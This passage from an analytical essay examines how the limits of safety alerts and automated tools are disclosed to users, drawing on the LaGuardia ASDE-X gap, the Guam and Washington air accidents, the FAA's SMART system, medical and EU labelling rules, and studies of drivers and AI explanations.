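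This mixture matters more under the FAA's newer system, the Surface Awareness Initiative, a cheaper display for towers that have neither ASDE-X nor a similar system called ASSC. It relies on signals that aircraft and vehicles broadcast, so vehicles without transmitters do not appear on it, according to the 2025 notice to airports. (The 2026 press release mentions blue diamonds without distinguishing between the systems, but presumably refers to airports where other sensors can detect the vehicle.) The FAA's *Enhancing Surface Safety*, a guide to the transmitters, lists the older systems at 44 airports and the new one as planned for 220 by 2028. Under that plan, most towers with a surface display will have one that can show a taxiway as empty when a truck without a transmitter is on it.

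This gap is wider than the one at LaGuardia but easier to explain, because any vehicle that does not transmit has no symbol. The ASDE-X gap depends on how many vehicles there are and how close together they are. A controller who has seen the system track single trucks without transponders for years can reasonably expect it to track the next one, and has no reason to think about spacing. As more vehicles get transmitters, controllers using the new display may stop looking out of the window for the few that do not transmit, though nobody appears to have tested this.

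### What the controllers believed

The preliminary report is good evidence of a gap in the system's coverage. Nothing published so far shows that either controller on duty believed the system would alert them to the truck, or that such a belief contributed to the collision.

The known facts fit other explanations at least as well. The controller who sent the truck across had cleared the aircraft to land 117 seconds earlier, so he had information about both without any alert. Between the two clearances, he was handling radio calls on two frequencies because his colleague was coordinating the emergency. He could have forgotten the aircraft or misjudged how near it was, whatever he thought about ASDE-X. He also noticed the danger within about 11 seconds without an alert, which would be unexpected if he had been relying on the software to detect conflicts. The Straits Times' *US air safety board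 probes controller as part of investigation* describes a recording in which a controller, apparently the same one, said afterwards that he had been dealing with an emergency and had "messed up". He did not mention the alert system. Homendy warned against blaming distraction in what she called a heavy workload environment.

Staffing may also have mattered. Ryan (2026) reported in August, in *FAA Moves To Fire LaGuardia Controllers*, that the FAA is moving to dismiss two other controllers who left about an hour before their shifts ended that night. The NTSB has not decided whether their absence contributed, and that shift normally had two people.

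Official descriptions of ASDE-X could give people too broad an idea of what it covered. An old FAA web page, *Airport Surface Detection Equipment, Model X (ASDE-X)*, described "detailed coverage" of movement on runways and taxiways. A month after the crash, a Port Authority spokesman still described transponders as an extra layer for systems that "already track ground movements", according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Transponders to be installed on New York area airport ground vehicles*. Controllers, however, see unlabelled symbols at work and have probably watched some of them merge, so they may have known the display's limits very well. But they could have known that the display was unreliable for groups of vehicles without realising that this would disable the alert.

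Investigators began interviewing controllers two days after the crash, but the preliminary report summarises only what the fire crews and a flight attendant told them. The useful questions for each controller are what he expected ASDE-X to do about a line of vehicles without transponders, and whether he looked at the display before giving permission to cross. Their answers will need some caution, because everyone involved has since learned that there was no alert and why. Training records are free of this hindsight and could show whether anybody had told LaGuardia's controllers about the gap (the FAA has rules on telling controllers about the limits of alerts), though not whether they remembered it on the night.

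The tower's logs may show more about what the controllers had learned from experience, because the FAA's 2014 instructions required towers to record every safety logic alert. If the logs show that ASDE-X had often given alerts for vehicles without transponders, the controllers had reason to expect it to do so again. If they show no such alerts in years of fire trucks crossing runways, the controllers could hardly have learned to expect one from the system's behaviour, although they could have got that expectation from training or from the display itself.

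## How air traffic control states the limits of its alerts

LaGuardia's controllers had to keep the fire truck and the jet apart whether or not the alert system could track the truck. Controllers keep that kind of responsibility with every *safety net*, the air traffic control term for an automatic alert that backs up the controller. IFATCA (2025), the international federation of controllers' associations, defines a safety net as a function whose "sole purpose" is to alert a pilot or controller to an imminent situation, such as two aircraft colliding or one flying into the ground. Two common examples, neither of which needs AI, are *short-term conflict alert*, which predicts that two aircraft will come too close together, and *minimum safe altitude warning*, which detects an aircraft flying too low over terrain.

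The word "imminent" limits when a safety net gives an alert. If two aircraft will meet in ten minutes, the safety net normally gives none, although the controller should already be dealing with them.

An alert's name does not always show whether it is a safety net. According to IFATCA, short-term conflict alert can be either a tool for controllers or a safety net, depending on its settings. A controller who moves to a unit with different settings could expect warnings that the system there does not give.

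The FAA's JO 7110.65, the main order to American controllers, bases their duty on what they notice, whatever the software does. The edition that applied in January 2025, quoted in the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), required controllers to give a *safety alert*, a spoken warning to a pilot, if they were aware of an aircraft they judged to be unsafely close to terrain, an obstruction or another aircraft. PointSixtyFive, a website that reproduces the order, lists automatic warnings as one way to recognise the danger, alongside altitude readouts, radar observations and pilots' reports.

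Under the order, whether a controller could reasonably have noticed a danger depends on factors including the radar's limitations, workload, traffic and the time available. Even so, controllers "must remain vigilant". This requirement makes it clear that they are responsible when there is no alert, but it doesn't specify which events the alert cannot detect. Controllers need that information to decide well where to look first.

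### What local instructions must specify

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, makes each air traffic unit responsible for describing its own alerts. The 2007 edition of its air traffic procedures, Doc 4444, listed seven things that a unit's local instructions on short-term conflict alert had to specify. For each one, the right-hand column below gives an example of what a controller might wrongly assume if the instructions left it out.

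| Local instructions had to specify | Possible mistake without it |
|---|---|
| Which types of flight can trigger an alert | Every aircraft on the display can trigger one |
| In which sectors or areas the alert operates | It operates everywhere on the display |
| How the display shows an alert | Every alert makes a sound |
| In general terms, what triggers an alert and how much warning it gives | There will be time to finish another task first |
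| In which airspace staff may inhibit the alert, and under what conditions | An alert that worked here yesterday is on today |
| When staff may inhibit alerts for individual flights | Two aircraft in the same airspace have the same protection |
| What procedures apply to inhibited airspace and flights | Nobody needs to do anything differently |

*Inhibition* means deliberately switching off an alert for a given area, flight or condition. The list for minimum safe altitude warning was similar but also included the minimum altitudes themselves. ICAO's *Air Traffic Management* (2016) replaced the 2007 edition, and ICAO has since amended it several times, including an amendment that took effect on 28 November 2024. Anyone writing local instructions now should check these items against the amended text.

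This list is an unusually thorough disclosure of scope. It covers limits by type of flight, place and condition, and the last item covers what staff should do about a gap as well as where it is. But these are mostly limits that somebody has chosen. A unit could complete all seven items without discovering a problem like LaGuardia's, where the system could not form reliable tracks because vehicles were standing close together, even though nobody had decided to exclude them.

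Local instructions also depend on the people who write and teach them. EUROCONTROL, a European intergovernmental air traffic organisation, publishes guidelines for minimum safe altitude warning. The guidelines set minimum requirements and give guidance on defining, implementing and optimising the system (EUROCONTROL, 2017). The requirements cover training, local instructions and controllers' actions separately from the warning's technical capabilities. They also include analyses of the warning's performance, which could reveal unintended limits.

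Official texts on altitude warnings can also disagree. A French *Safety Recommendation* (2023) asked ICAO to remove inconsistencies in procedures and wording between Doc 4444 and another of its manuals. It also asked that controllers always convey urgency and remind the crew of the local air pressure setting. An altimeter with the wrong setting shows the wrong altitude, so a crew may be dangerously low while their instruments look normal.

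### Guam, 1997: a warning switched off near the airport

Early on 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 was approaching Guam when it hit high ground about three miles from the airport. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to the NTSB's *Controlled flight into terrain, Korean Air Flight 801, Boeing 747-300, HL7468* (2000). Guam had a minimum safe altitude warning system, but the FAA had inhibited it around the airport.

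The investigators held the crew mainly responsible because the captain had not properly briefed or flown the approach, and the other two crew members had not effectively monitored him. The NTSB listed the FAA's "intentional inhibition" of the warning and its failure to manage the system adequately among the contributing factors. The FAA's own account, *Boeing 747-300*, explains that the FAA inhibited the warning because of concerns about reliability. It restates the NTSB's finding without the word "intentional" or the criticism of how the FAA managed the system.

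Every aircraft that lands has to fly close to the ground, so a system that looks for low aircraft is likely to give many false warnings near an airport. Inhibiting the warning there removes those false alarms, but it also removes some of the alerts that matter most, such as one for a crew that has descended too early and may hit a hill.

The crash was an out-of-scope event because the inhibition prevented the system from giving that warning. Better radar or more careful maintenance would not have changed this. The system was presumably designed to detect an aircraft in that position, so anyone who knew its purpose but not its settings would have expected a warning.

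The NTSB found that the FAA had inhibited the warning deliberately, so somebody at the agency must have known. The controllers on duty may still have been unaware of the decision. One account says a faulty software installation disabled the warning without their knowledge, and the NTSB's finding contradicts only the claim that it was an accident. The pilots had no direct way to check, because the system warns controllers and does not appear on cockpit instruments.

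Even if the controllers did not know about the gap in coverage, they may not have been relying on the warning. In its statement of causes, the NTSB criticises the FAA's decision and its management of the system, but does not mention what controllers believed about the warning's coverage. Guam is therefore strong evidence that an organisation can remove part of an alert's coverage and then manage the gap badly, but much weaker evidence that a mistaken belief about coverage contributed to the crash.

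### Washington, 2025: alerts that worked as designed

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The tower's alert system and the jet's collision-avoidance system both detected the danger. The table lists their warnings and one that, according to an NTSB simulation, the helicopter pilots could have received.

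| Before collision | Warning or response | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| 48 s | An app on the helicopter pilots' tablets could have warned them | They were probably not using it, and its sound did not play in their helmets |
| 26 s | The tower's conflict alert activates | It looks and sounds the same for minor and severe conflicts |
| About 20 s | The jet's crew hear "Traffic, traffic"; the controller contacts the helicopter | The jet's system cannot tell its crew to climb or descend at that height |
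| 17 s | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet | A brief transmission from the helicopter blocks much of the message |
| About 1 s | The jet's crew see the helicopter | Too late to avoid it |

The conflict alert uses three methods to predict a collision. Some project the aircraft's paths, while others use their current positions. The controller sees the same flashing letters and hears the same sound whichever method detects a problem, so he has to use other information to judge how serious it is.

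Most alerts turn out not to matter. A 2007 analysis cited by the NTSB estimated that 81–87% of 607 conflict alerts at 22 American facilities were nuisance alerts. At Reagan National, the alert sound was audible during 18 of the controller's radio transmissions in the half hour before the collision, although one alert could last through several transmissions. Controllers reported that the alert often sounded for aircraft on diverging paths, or continued after they had solved the problem.

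On the night of the collision, the alert activated as the controller was finishing a transmission to another helicopter. He responded about six seconds later, so he does not appear to have ignored it. The evidence on nuisance alerts concerns whether people act on the alerts they receive. The NTSB recommended that the FAA make alerts show how severe a conflict is. This was meant to reduce controllers' mental workload, and it would probably speed up their response to the worst conflicts.

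The limit on the jet's own system is closer to the one at Guam. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) can give a *traffic advisory*, which tells the crew to look for another aircraft, or a *resolution advisory*, which tells them how to avoid it, for example by climbing. It gives no resolution advisories below 900 feet during a descent or below 1,100 feet during a climb. The jet was too low, so its crew received only a traffic advisory.

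Designers set these heights when aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger resolution advisories in arriving aircraft. Newer transponders can transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, which can prevent many of these false alerts, but nobody has lowered the heights.

### What the pilots knew

PSA's flight manual gave the 900-foot limit on resolution advisories in one short sentence, the fifth of six points on responding to them. The cockpit display also shows "TA ONLY", meaning traffic advisories only, whenever resolution advisories are unavailable. When investigators asked five PSA pilots about the limits, only one gave the correct height for resolution advisories.

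This is direct evidence of what users know about a system's limits, but five is a small sample, and none of them was flying the accident aircraft. Some may have known that the system stops giving instructions near the ground but not remembered the exact height. Still, most of the people asked could not state a limit that was both in the manual and on the display.

The on-screen label appears when the limit applies, so pilots don't have to remember a number. But they see "TA ONLY" on every normal landing, because the aircraft has to pass below 900 feet, and they may come to treat it as part of the routine. The jet's crew were also busy with a turning approach to a different runway, and the NTSB judged that they had little capacity left to search for traffic.

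Knowing the limit might not have changed what the pilots did. PSA trained its pilots not to manoeuvre because of a traffic advisory alone. Above 900 feet, they can look for the other aircraft and expect an instruction if the danger grows. The training was the same below 900 feet, where no such instruction can come. Telling people about a limit is much more useful if they also know what to do when it applies. ICAO's seventh item, on procedures for inhibited airspace and flights, addresses this kind of problem for ground alerts.

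TCAS can detect nearby traffic without determining its direction, in which case it shows only distance and altitude. PSA's pilots learned about this in the classroom but never received it in writing. The aircraft manufacturer's manual described it, but PSA's crews did not have that manual, and the two PSA manuals on the aircraft's systems and operation did not mention it. The airline's simulator software could not reproduce this condition.

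The clearest mistaken belief about protection concerned a published chart of helicopter routes near the airport. The routes had altitude limits that dropped closer to the runways. Three Army pilots from the battalion involved said they had assumed that staying at or below those limits would keep them clear of airliners, but the FAA had not designed the routes to do this. A helicopter at the permitted 200 feet over the river's eastern shoreline would have had only about 75 feet of vertical separation from an aircraft approaching runway 33.

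The pilots also overestimated the protection they got from charted altitudes, which are not alerts. The NTSB found this mistake understandable. The altitudes got lower near the airport, and an agreement with the tower required the battalion to follow them, so they seemed intended to keep aircraft apart. The Washington chart did not warn that they were not meant to do this, and it called them "maximum" in some places and "recommended" in others. The limit on TCAS, by contrast, was documented but poorly remembered.

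The NTSB's recommendations cover the equipment as well as the information, and include studying lower cut-off heights for ACAS Xa, a newer collision-avoidance system for airplanes. ACAS Xa's predictions are based partly on machine learning, but its cut-off heights are currently the same as those of TCAS II. In simulations of this accident, it gave a traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier but still gave no resolution advisory. When investigators modified it to give resolution advisories down to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%. Most of the benefit came from giving advisories at lower heights rather than from more advanced prediction.

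### What SMART recommends, and to whom

Unlike these alerts, the FAA's new AI system, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), forecasts where traffic, weather and limited capacity will cause delays. It uses about 200 data streams, including flight paths and controller staffing, and recommends changes to routes and departure times. *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* (Davis, 2026) describes it as predictive AI and machine learning, not generative AI.

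The FAA began using SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026 and expanded it to all 22 US air route traffic control centres on 10 November. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in the Washington area analyse the system's output and send scheduling recommendations to the national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre passes them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

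Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of the developer, Air Space Intelligence, told NPR that the tool is for traffic managers, who plan how flights move through the airspace as a whole. In the interview, published by KUNR as *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, he said that it was "not about automating air traffic control" and that a person decides whether to accept each recommendation. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool* reports a similar assurance from the FAA that SMART cannot replace controllers or take control of aircraft.

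These statements mainly address the fear that AI will take over from people. They are less useful for learning which problems SMART has checked for. A controller could know that a human makes the final decision and still assume that a recommended route is free of conflicts with other aircraft. The fact that three groups of people have handled the recommendation by then could encourage this assumption, even if they were mainly concerned with delay.

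Some descriptions of SMART could encourage the same mistake. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that officials present it as a way of reducing "congestion and conflicts in the air before they happen". To a controller, a conflict means two aircraft on course to pass too close together, and a reader could easily think SMART looks for these. But FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that the tool is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. Both descriptions could be accurate, since spreading traffic out may prevent some conflicts without the system looking for any particular one.

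The published results measure only how well SMART reroutes flights. AVweb reports that the FAA credits the system with better routes for 180 flights since the September launch, saving an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight. These figures come from the agency itself and don't cover how often people rejected a recommendation, why they did, or whether the recommended routes created extra work for the controllers who had to keep the aircraft apart.

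### The dispute over training

In a letter dated 13 October, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine SMART. According to AP, they wrote that frontline aviation safety workers apparently had "little to no input" into its development and had received limited training and information during its deployment. They also worried that it might interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information".

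Hallucination usually means that a generative model has invented something and presented it as fact, so the concern applies less to SMART, a predictive system, than to a chatbot. SMART can still be badly wrong, for example if it forecasts a gap in a storm and the gap closes. Controllers would need to know how uncertain its forecasts are and when they become out of date.

The complaint about training matters more for what controllers believe SMART covers. If they know little about the system, they may have to judge it by its name, its publicity and the recommendations they see. But the complaint is an allegation in a letter from politicians, who qualify it with "apparently". Davis reports that transportation officials said the FAA had carried out phased testing, employee training and assessments before the national expansion. Neither side's reported account describes what the training covered,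 so it is unclear whether staff learned the system's limits or mainly how to use it.

In a separate letter of 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers called on the FAA to suspend the initial rollout until it had answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight, and asked for details of a planned 90-day evaluation. National use began 50 days after the first deployment, so if the evaluation started on the first day, the FAA expanded the system before the evaluation ended. AVweb notes that the FAA's announcement of the expansion did not address the lawmakers' questions.

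On 13 November, three days after the expansion, the FAA halted flights because of a communications problem. Government officials and Air Space Intelligence said SMART had not caused it. The timing drew attention to SMART, but the halt is not evidence about the system's reliability or about what controllers think it does.

### What controllers and regulators ask of AI tools

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the American controllers' union, told NPR that it could not comment on SMART's effect on the workforce because it had not been involved in the system's design, testing or implementation. The union has not called SMART unsafe. Air Space Intelligence intends the tool for traffic managers, so it may have had less reason to consult controllers. But controllers handle the flights that SMART reroutes, so they are well placed to notice when a sensible plan for the whole airspace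 causes trouble in one part of it.

A central demand of IFATCA's guidance on new technology, *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), is that designers and operators develop tools together, with the goals of the whole system in mind. The guidance sets out four steps for introducing a tool into a control room: explain the reason for the project, identify which of the controllers' skills it affects, analyse the mental work involved, and test the result. The third step should be especially useful for finding mistaken beliefs about what the tool covers, because it requires designers to find out how controllers decide what to check.

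IFATCA also warns that AI and machine learning will bring new uncertainties that may reduce people's control. It opposes making controllers into monitors of automated systems, citing a 1951 report in which the psychologist Paul Fitts argued that people in air traffic control should have active roles. The monitoring experiments described earlier support this concern, since people with other work to do often missed failures in automation they were supposed to watch. However, IFATCA represents controllers, who have an interest in keeping their role, and its guidance is an argument about design, not a test of any AI tool.

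Regulators have so far focused more on who decides. The FAA requires its staff to review every SMART recommendation and allows local facilities to reject it. Mike O'Donnell, a former senior FAA official, told AP that there must also be a way to verify that the system isn't giving controllers wrong information. Human review helps with this only if reviewers know what the system hasn't checked. For a recommended route, they would need to know whether anyone has compared it with the paths of nearby aircraft, how old the weather forecast is, and which airspace restrictions the system took into account.

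## What makers must tell users, and whether telling them works

People who use an automated tool usually rely on its maker to tell them what it does not check. *Scope disclosure* is any statement, display or training that tells them this. Some laws require it, but the information often goes to the organisation that buys the tool, and the people who use the tool may never see it.

### What the law requires

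In the United States, makers of medical software must state its *intended use* to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, for example, is an AI program that helps hospitals decide which chest X-rays a radiologist should read first. The FDA record, which Innolitics reproduces, limits the program to adults and to two conditions, fluid or escaped air around the lung. The program affects only the reading order, and its makers do not intend it to direct attention to any part of the image.

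A radiologist who reads this statement can tell that a lung tumour is out of scope. But the software prioritises neither an X-ray that shows only a tumour nor a normal one, so the two look alike on the worklist. The FDA's requirements apply to labelling, meaning the instructions and other documents supplied with the product, so a hospital can have the full statement on file while its radiologists see only the reordered list. Software that marks suspicious areas on an image has similar labelling requirements but belongs to a separate class, listed as "medical image analyzer" in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations.

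Labels for triage software must also summarise the maker's performance tests. According to FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, the summary must include the program's diagnostic accuracy, statistical uncertainty, and separate results for factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment. These figures do not show what share of all urgent problems the program covers. To estimate that, a hospital would have to count how often other urgent problems appear on its own X-rays.

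In the European Union, Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to give deployers, usually organisations such as hospitals or employers, instructions that describe the system's capabilities and limitations. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the individuals overseeing them can understand the relevant limits and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. Neither duty applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

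Cars mostly follow separate rules. UN Regulation No. 171, in force since 2024, covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. Carmakers must publish free information about what such a system can and cannot do, in addition to the owner's manual, and the car must notify the driver when the system detects that it has reached a limit. Someone who borrows or rents the car would get that notice but probably wouldn't look up the published information. The regulation does not cover blind-spot monitors, and the United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations.

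### Telling drivers before they start

Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, studied how the first description drivers receive affects their later beliefs. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a doctoral thesis from the same project, describes the experiment. Its 51 participants were in three groups of 17, each given a different description of the same adaptive cruise control. One description was correct and included situations the system's sensors could not handle. Another was idealised and left those situations out. The third warned of extra problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of motorway in a simulator three times within six weeks.

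During each drive, participants also worked on a visual task unrelated to driving. A driver who expects trouble should do less of this task, so their completion rate showed how ready they were for the system to reach a limit. Correctly informed drivers did less of the task when such a situation arose, but drivers given the idealised description did so only after they had experienced the problem once.

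The experiment used events outside the system's scope and also measured what people believed about that scope. It is therefore a much closer match for partial coverage than the monitoring experiments described earlier, where the automation missed things it was supposed to catch. The groups were small and the hazards were simulated, but the result favors disclosure. People who knew about a limit behaved differently the first time they met it, which is when an uninformed driver is most at risk.

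The drivers who were warned about problems that never occurred show how easily this benefit can disappear. Those problems faded from their understanding of the system, and by the second drive they were already less ready for them. Forgetting the warnings did no harm because they were false, but a driver can't tell a false warning from a true one about something rare. If the manual for a blind-spot monitor says the monitor does not detect bicycles, and no bicycle appears in the blind spot for two months, the driver will probably forget that warning too.

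A smaller study on real roads found the same fading. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, followed drivers as they learned to use adaptive cruise control. According to the thesis, 15 people with no experience of the system read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times in two months. Their learning, trust and acceptance followed a power law, which for a rising score can be written as

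y(n) = y(1) × n^b

where n is the number of drives and b is between 0 and 1. Under such a law, the second drive raises the score by the same percentage as the next two drives together, and by the same percentage again as the four after those. Most of the change therefore happens early. Here it levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel. Limits that the drivers had read about but not met still tended to drop out of their understanding.

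The thesis recommends explaining a system mainly during the first few uses and then occasionally reminding drivers of its limits, for example on the dashboard display. Its two studies support the reasons for this advice, but neither tested whether reminders keep drivers from forgetting those limits.

### Trained drivers who still crashed

Remembering a limit may not be enough either. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, put 106 Volvo employees in a car that drove itself almost perfectly around a test track. It followed another car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved to reveal either a stationary inflatable car or a filled rubbish bag about three seconds ahead.

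For the first 30 people, who had received only short instructions, the test car braked by itself. The other 76 had to act to avoid hitting the object. Sixteen of them had read a two-page manual, which stressed that the driver was responsible for safety and had to supervise the car continuously. The remaining 60 had received 30 minutes of training, which for most of them took place between a day and two weeks before the drive. They were told that the car did not detect objects on the road and shown a video of a driver having to brake or steer around one.

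Of these 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed. Among the trained drivers, 8 of the 30 who met the bag hit it, and 8 of the 30 who met the model car hit the car. They did no better with the bag even though it was clearly outside the system's scope, since the training had mentioned objects on the road. Drivers could more easily have misunderstood the limit for a stationary car, because the system had been detecting and following a moving one for half an hour.

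The experiment partly tested whether keeping people attentive would solve the problem. The car warned drivers who looked away too long, and half of the trained group also got warnings when they took their hands off the wheel. These reminders worked as intended. In the first experiment, 11 of 30 drivers had looked away for more than eight seconds at a time, but none of the 16 drivers given reminders and the manual did. Five of those 16 still drove into the bag, and all five were looking at the road throughout the last five seconds. Among the trained drivers with hands-on-wheel warnings, nine of 30 crashed, seven of them with their hands on the wheel.

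Many drivers expected the car to deal with the object. One trained driver who crashed recalled, "At first I thought, no it might handle this", and most of the 16 said they had realised too late that they had to act. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 among those who didn't. But they gave these ratings afterwards, and a driver who has just crashed may report high trust to explain the crash.

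Inattention probably still played some part in the crashes. In the last five seconds, 38% of the trained drivers who crashed glanced away from the road, compared with 7% of those who avoided the object. A driver with three seconds to react has little time to look elsewhere. Some participants also said that a test-track crash would probably not be dangerous. Two of the five who hit the bag after reading the manual had decided not to intervene. The 28% is therefore a poor guide to how often trained drivers would crash on real roads.

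The 28% figure also doesn't show that the instructions failed to help, because no group of uninstructed drivers faced an object that the car would not brake for. Without any instructions, the share might have been much higher. The nearest comparison is between two levels of detail in the instructions. Among drivers who got only attention reminders, 5 of the 16 with the manual hit the bag, compared with 4 of the 15 with the training. The margin of error on that five-point difference is about 32 points either way, so the groups were too small to detect even a large benefit from the training.

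Victor and colleagues showed that a driver can be correctly told about a limit, look straight at an example of it and still wait for the car to act. They conclude that designers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to take an active part. Half an hour of faultless driving, more recent than the training, had given these drivers a reason to expect more of the car. The training also described a category, "objects on road", and each driver had about three seconds to recognise that the bag belonged to it.

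### Correcting a wrong inference as it arises

Another approach is to tell people about a limit just when they are about to overlook it. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), a September preprint, tested this with explanations of AI decisions. An explanation, like a monitor, covers only certain questions, and readers may think it covers more. The study measured what people believed the explanations covered, but it did not involve monitoring or require anyone to detect a hazard.

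The researchers trained a model to score applications for a higher credit card limit, using six facts about each applicant. They used three common kinds of explanation:

- A *feature importance* chart shows how much each fact raised or lowered this applicant's score.
- A *counterfactual* gives the smallest changes that would have led to a different result.
- An *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curve shows how the score would change if one fact changed and the others stayed the same.

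They first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning. Each person studied the explanations one at a time and answered four questions about the applicant using only what was in front of them. No single explanation could answer all four. People generally found the answer when an explanation contained it, but when it didn't, they rarely said so and instead worked out an answer from their own assumptions. For example, all nine judged how important a fact was from the height, shape or steepness of its ICE curve, but the curve shows what would happen to the score if the fact changed, not how much the fact contributed to the current score.

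A driver makes the same kind of mistake by taking an unlit blind-spot light to mean that no cyclist is there. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because users need to know how an explanation was made to see what it leaves out, and the display doesn't show them how it was made.

Giving people more information did not reliably help. Showing all three explanations on one screen made the missing answers available, but participants tended to pick a favourite and keep using it for everything. Some took the others as confirmation of what they already believed. A chatbot that responded to each question with the right explanation did little better, because it never corrected their misreading of the first one.

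The researchers therefore built a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, which identifies what the user wants to know and checks whether the explanation on the screen can provide it. If not, the chatbot explains why and shows a different explanation that can. The design draws on research into *refutation texts*, which state a common misconception, explain why it is wrong and supply a correct alternative. For a blind-spot monitor, such a text might explain that the monitor does not reliably detect bicycles, so an unlit warning light does not mean that no cyclist is there, and the driver has to look over her shoulder to check.

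The main experiment had 316 online participants in six groups of 51 to 54, half of which saw feature importance charts and half ICE curves. The baseline groups got the explanation with a short note on what it showed. Other groups could question a chatbot that explained when and why the explanation did not support an answer but went no further, which the researchers call scope disclosure. The remaining groups had the full Navigator. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants. They then lost access to it, and everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. The right answer to six of the ten was "cannot tell from this explanation".

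| Share of unanswerable questions that people recognised | Note only | Scope disclosure | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance chart | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curve | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The Navigator outperformed the note by 37.0 percentage points for the charts and 44.2 for the curves. It outperformed scope disclosure by 16.0 points for the charts and 26.3 for the curves.

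With the Navigator, scores on the four questions that the explanation did answer rose from 67.6% to 80.4% for the charts, and by 13.4 points for the curves. Those scores would have fallen if people had done well on the other six questions just by learning to answer "cannot tell" to everything, so people had become better at separating the two kinds of question.

Part of the improvement over the note may come from extra practice, since both chatbot groups spent six or seven minutes asking questions and the baseline groups did not. Practice cannot explain much of the difference between the two chatbots, because people used them for similar lengths of time. The researchers suggest that seeing the right explanation made the limits of the original clearer by contrast. But the experiment had no group that received the right explanation without the correction, so the only evidence that the explanation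 alone would not be enough comes from the nine interviews.

Some of the published overall scores also do not match the separate results. With four answerable and six unanswerable chart questions, the baseline group's overall score should be about 44%, but the paper reports 49.3%. The Navigator's overall score is too high by a similar amount, so correcting both would hardly change the gap between them.

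The baseline result bears on the law because the short note described what the explanation communicated, much as an intended-use statement describes what a program detects. People who had read the note still recognised fewer than a third of the questions the explanation could not answer. Radiologists know far more about X-rays than these participants knew about AI, so they may correctly infer from "fluid or air around the lung" what a tool doesn't check. But this experiment suggests that many people who are told only what a tool covers will not work out the rest by themselves.

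### At purchase, in training, on the display or at the moment of need

No study compares all four occasions with the same tool and the same users. The table brings together the evidence on each.

| When users learn of a limit | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| At purchase | Users form correct expectations before they develop habits | Sellers rarely explain limits, and users forget those they do not meet |
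| In training | Users can practise and ask questions | 16 of 60 trained drivers still hit the object |
| On the display | The message reaches whoever is using the tool | People get used to a message they see every day |
| At the moment of need | The limit relates to the decision the user is making | The tool has to recognise that it has reached its limit |

Information given at purchase also reaches the people who decide how others will use a tool. A hospital that knows its triage program covers two conditions can set a maximum waiting time for every other X-ray, which protects patients even if no radiologist reads the label. A private car owner is both buyer and user, with no organisation to set such rules for her, so she has to remember any limit the seller mentioned.

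Training could help people remember a system's limits by letting them experience one instead of just describing it. AAA Foundation's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS* reports a study in which 16 drivers new to adaptive cruise control met ordinary and unusual situations in a simulator. Recreating those situations on a real road might be impractical or dangerous. A driver who sees a blind-spot light stay off as a simulated cyclist passes may remember that limit longer than if she had read about it in a manual, though she may still start to forget it after months in which no cyclist appears.

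The best time to tell users about a limit seems to be when they need to know it, and this is where monitors differ most from explanations. The Navigator can correct a wrong inference because the user types a question that reveals it. It had many chances to do so, since more than three quarters of the questions that participants typed were outside the scope of the explanation on the screen. A driver who assumes that the next lane is empty doesn't ask a question. To warn the driver at that moment that it doesn't detect cyclists, the monitor would first have to detect the cyclist, and then it could turn on the light instead.

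The difficulty is smaller when coverage depends on conditions. A camera can often detect that snow is blocking it, and an alert system has a record of which areas staff have switched off. The tool only needs to detect its own state, not the hazard, and it can show a label for as long as its coverage is reduced. Users may stop noticing the label if it appears often, as airline pilots may with "TA ONLY".

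If a monitor does not cover a certain kind of object, designers could show a warning in places where that object is likely to appear. For example, when the map shows that a car has entered a street with a cycle lane, the car could briefly remind the driver that the monitor does not cover bicycles. The driver would see the reminder near the time she needs it, and the car would not have to detect anyone. But the reminder would also appear hundreds of times when no cyclist was there, and it is unclear whether drivers would still notice it after a month.

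### If nobody reads the warnings

Disclosure probably helps less in ordinary use than in these studies, because most owners can skip a manual or close a message unread. Participants in all of the studies had to take in the information, because the researchers gave it to them and, in the chatbot experiment, made them ask questions.

Reading is also just one of several steps. Let r be the share of users who read about a limit, m the share of those readers who remember it when the hazard appears, and a the share of those who then act on it. The share of users whom the disclosure can protect is

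r × m × a

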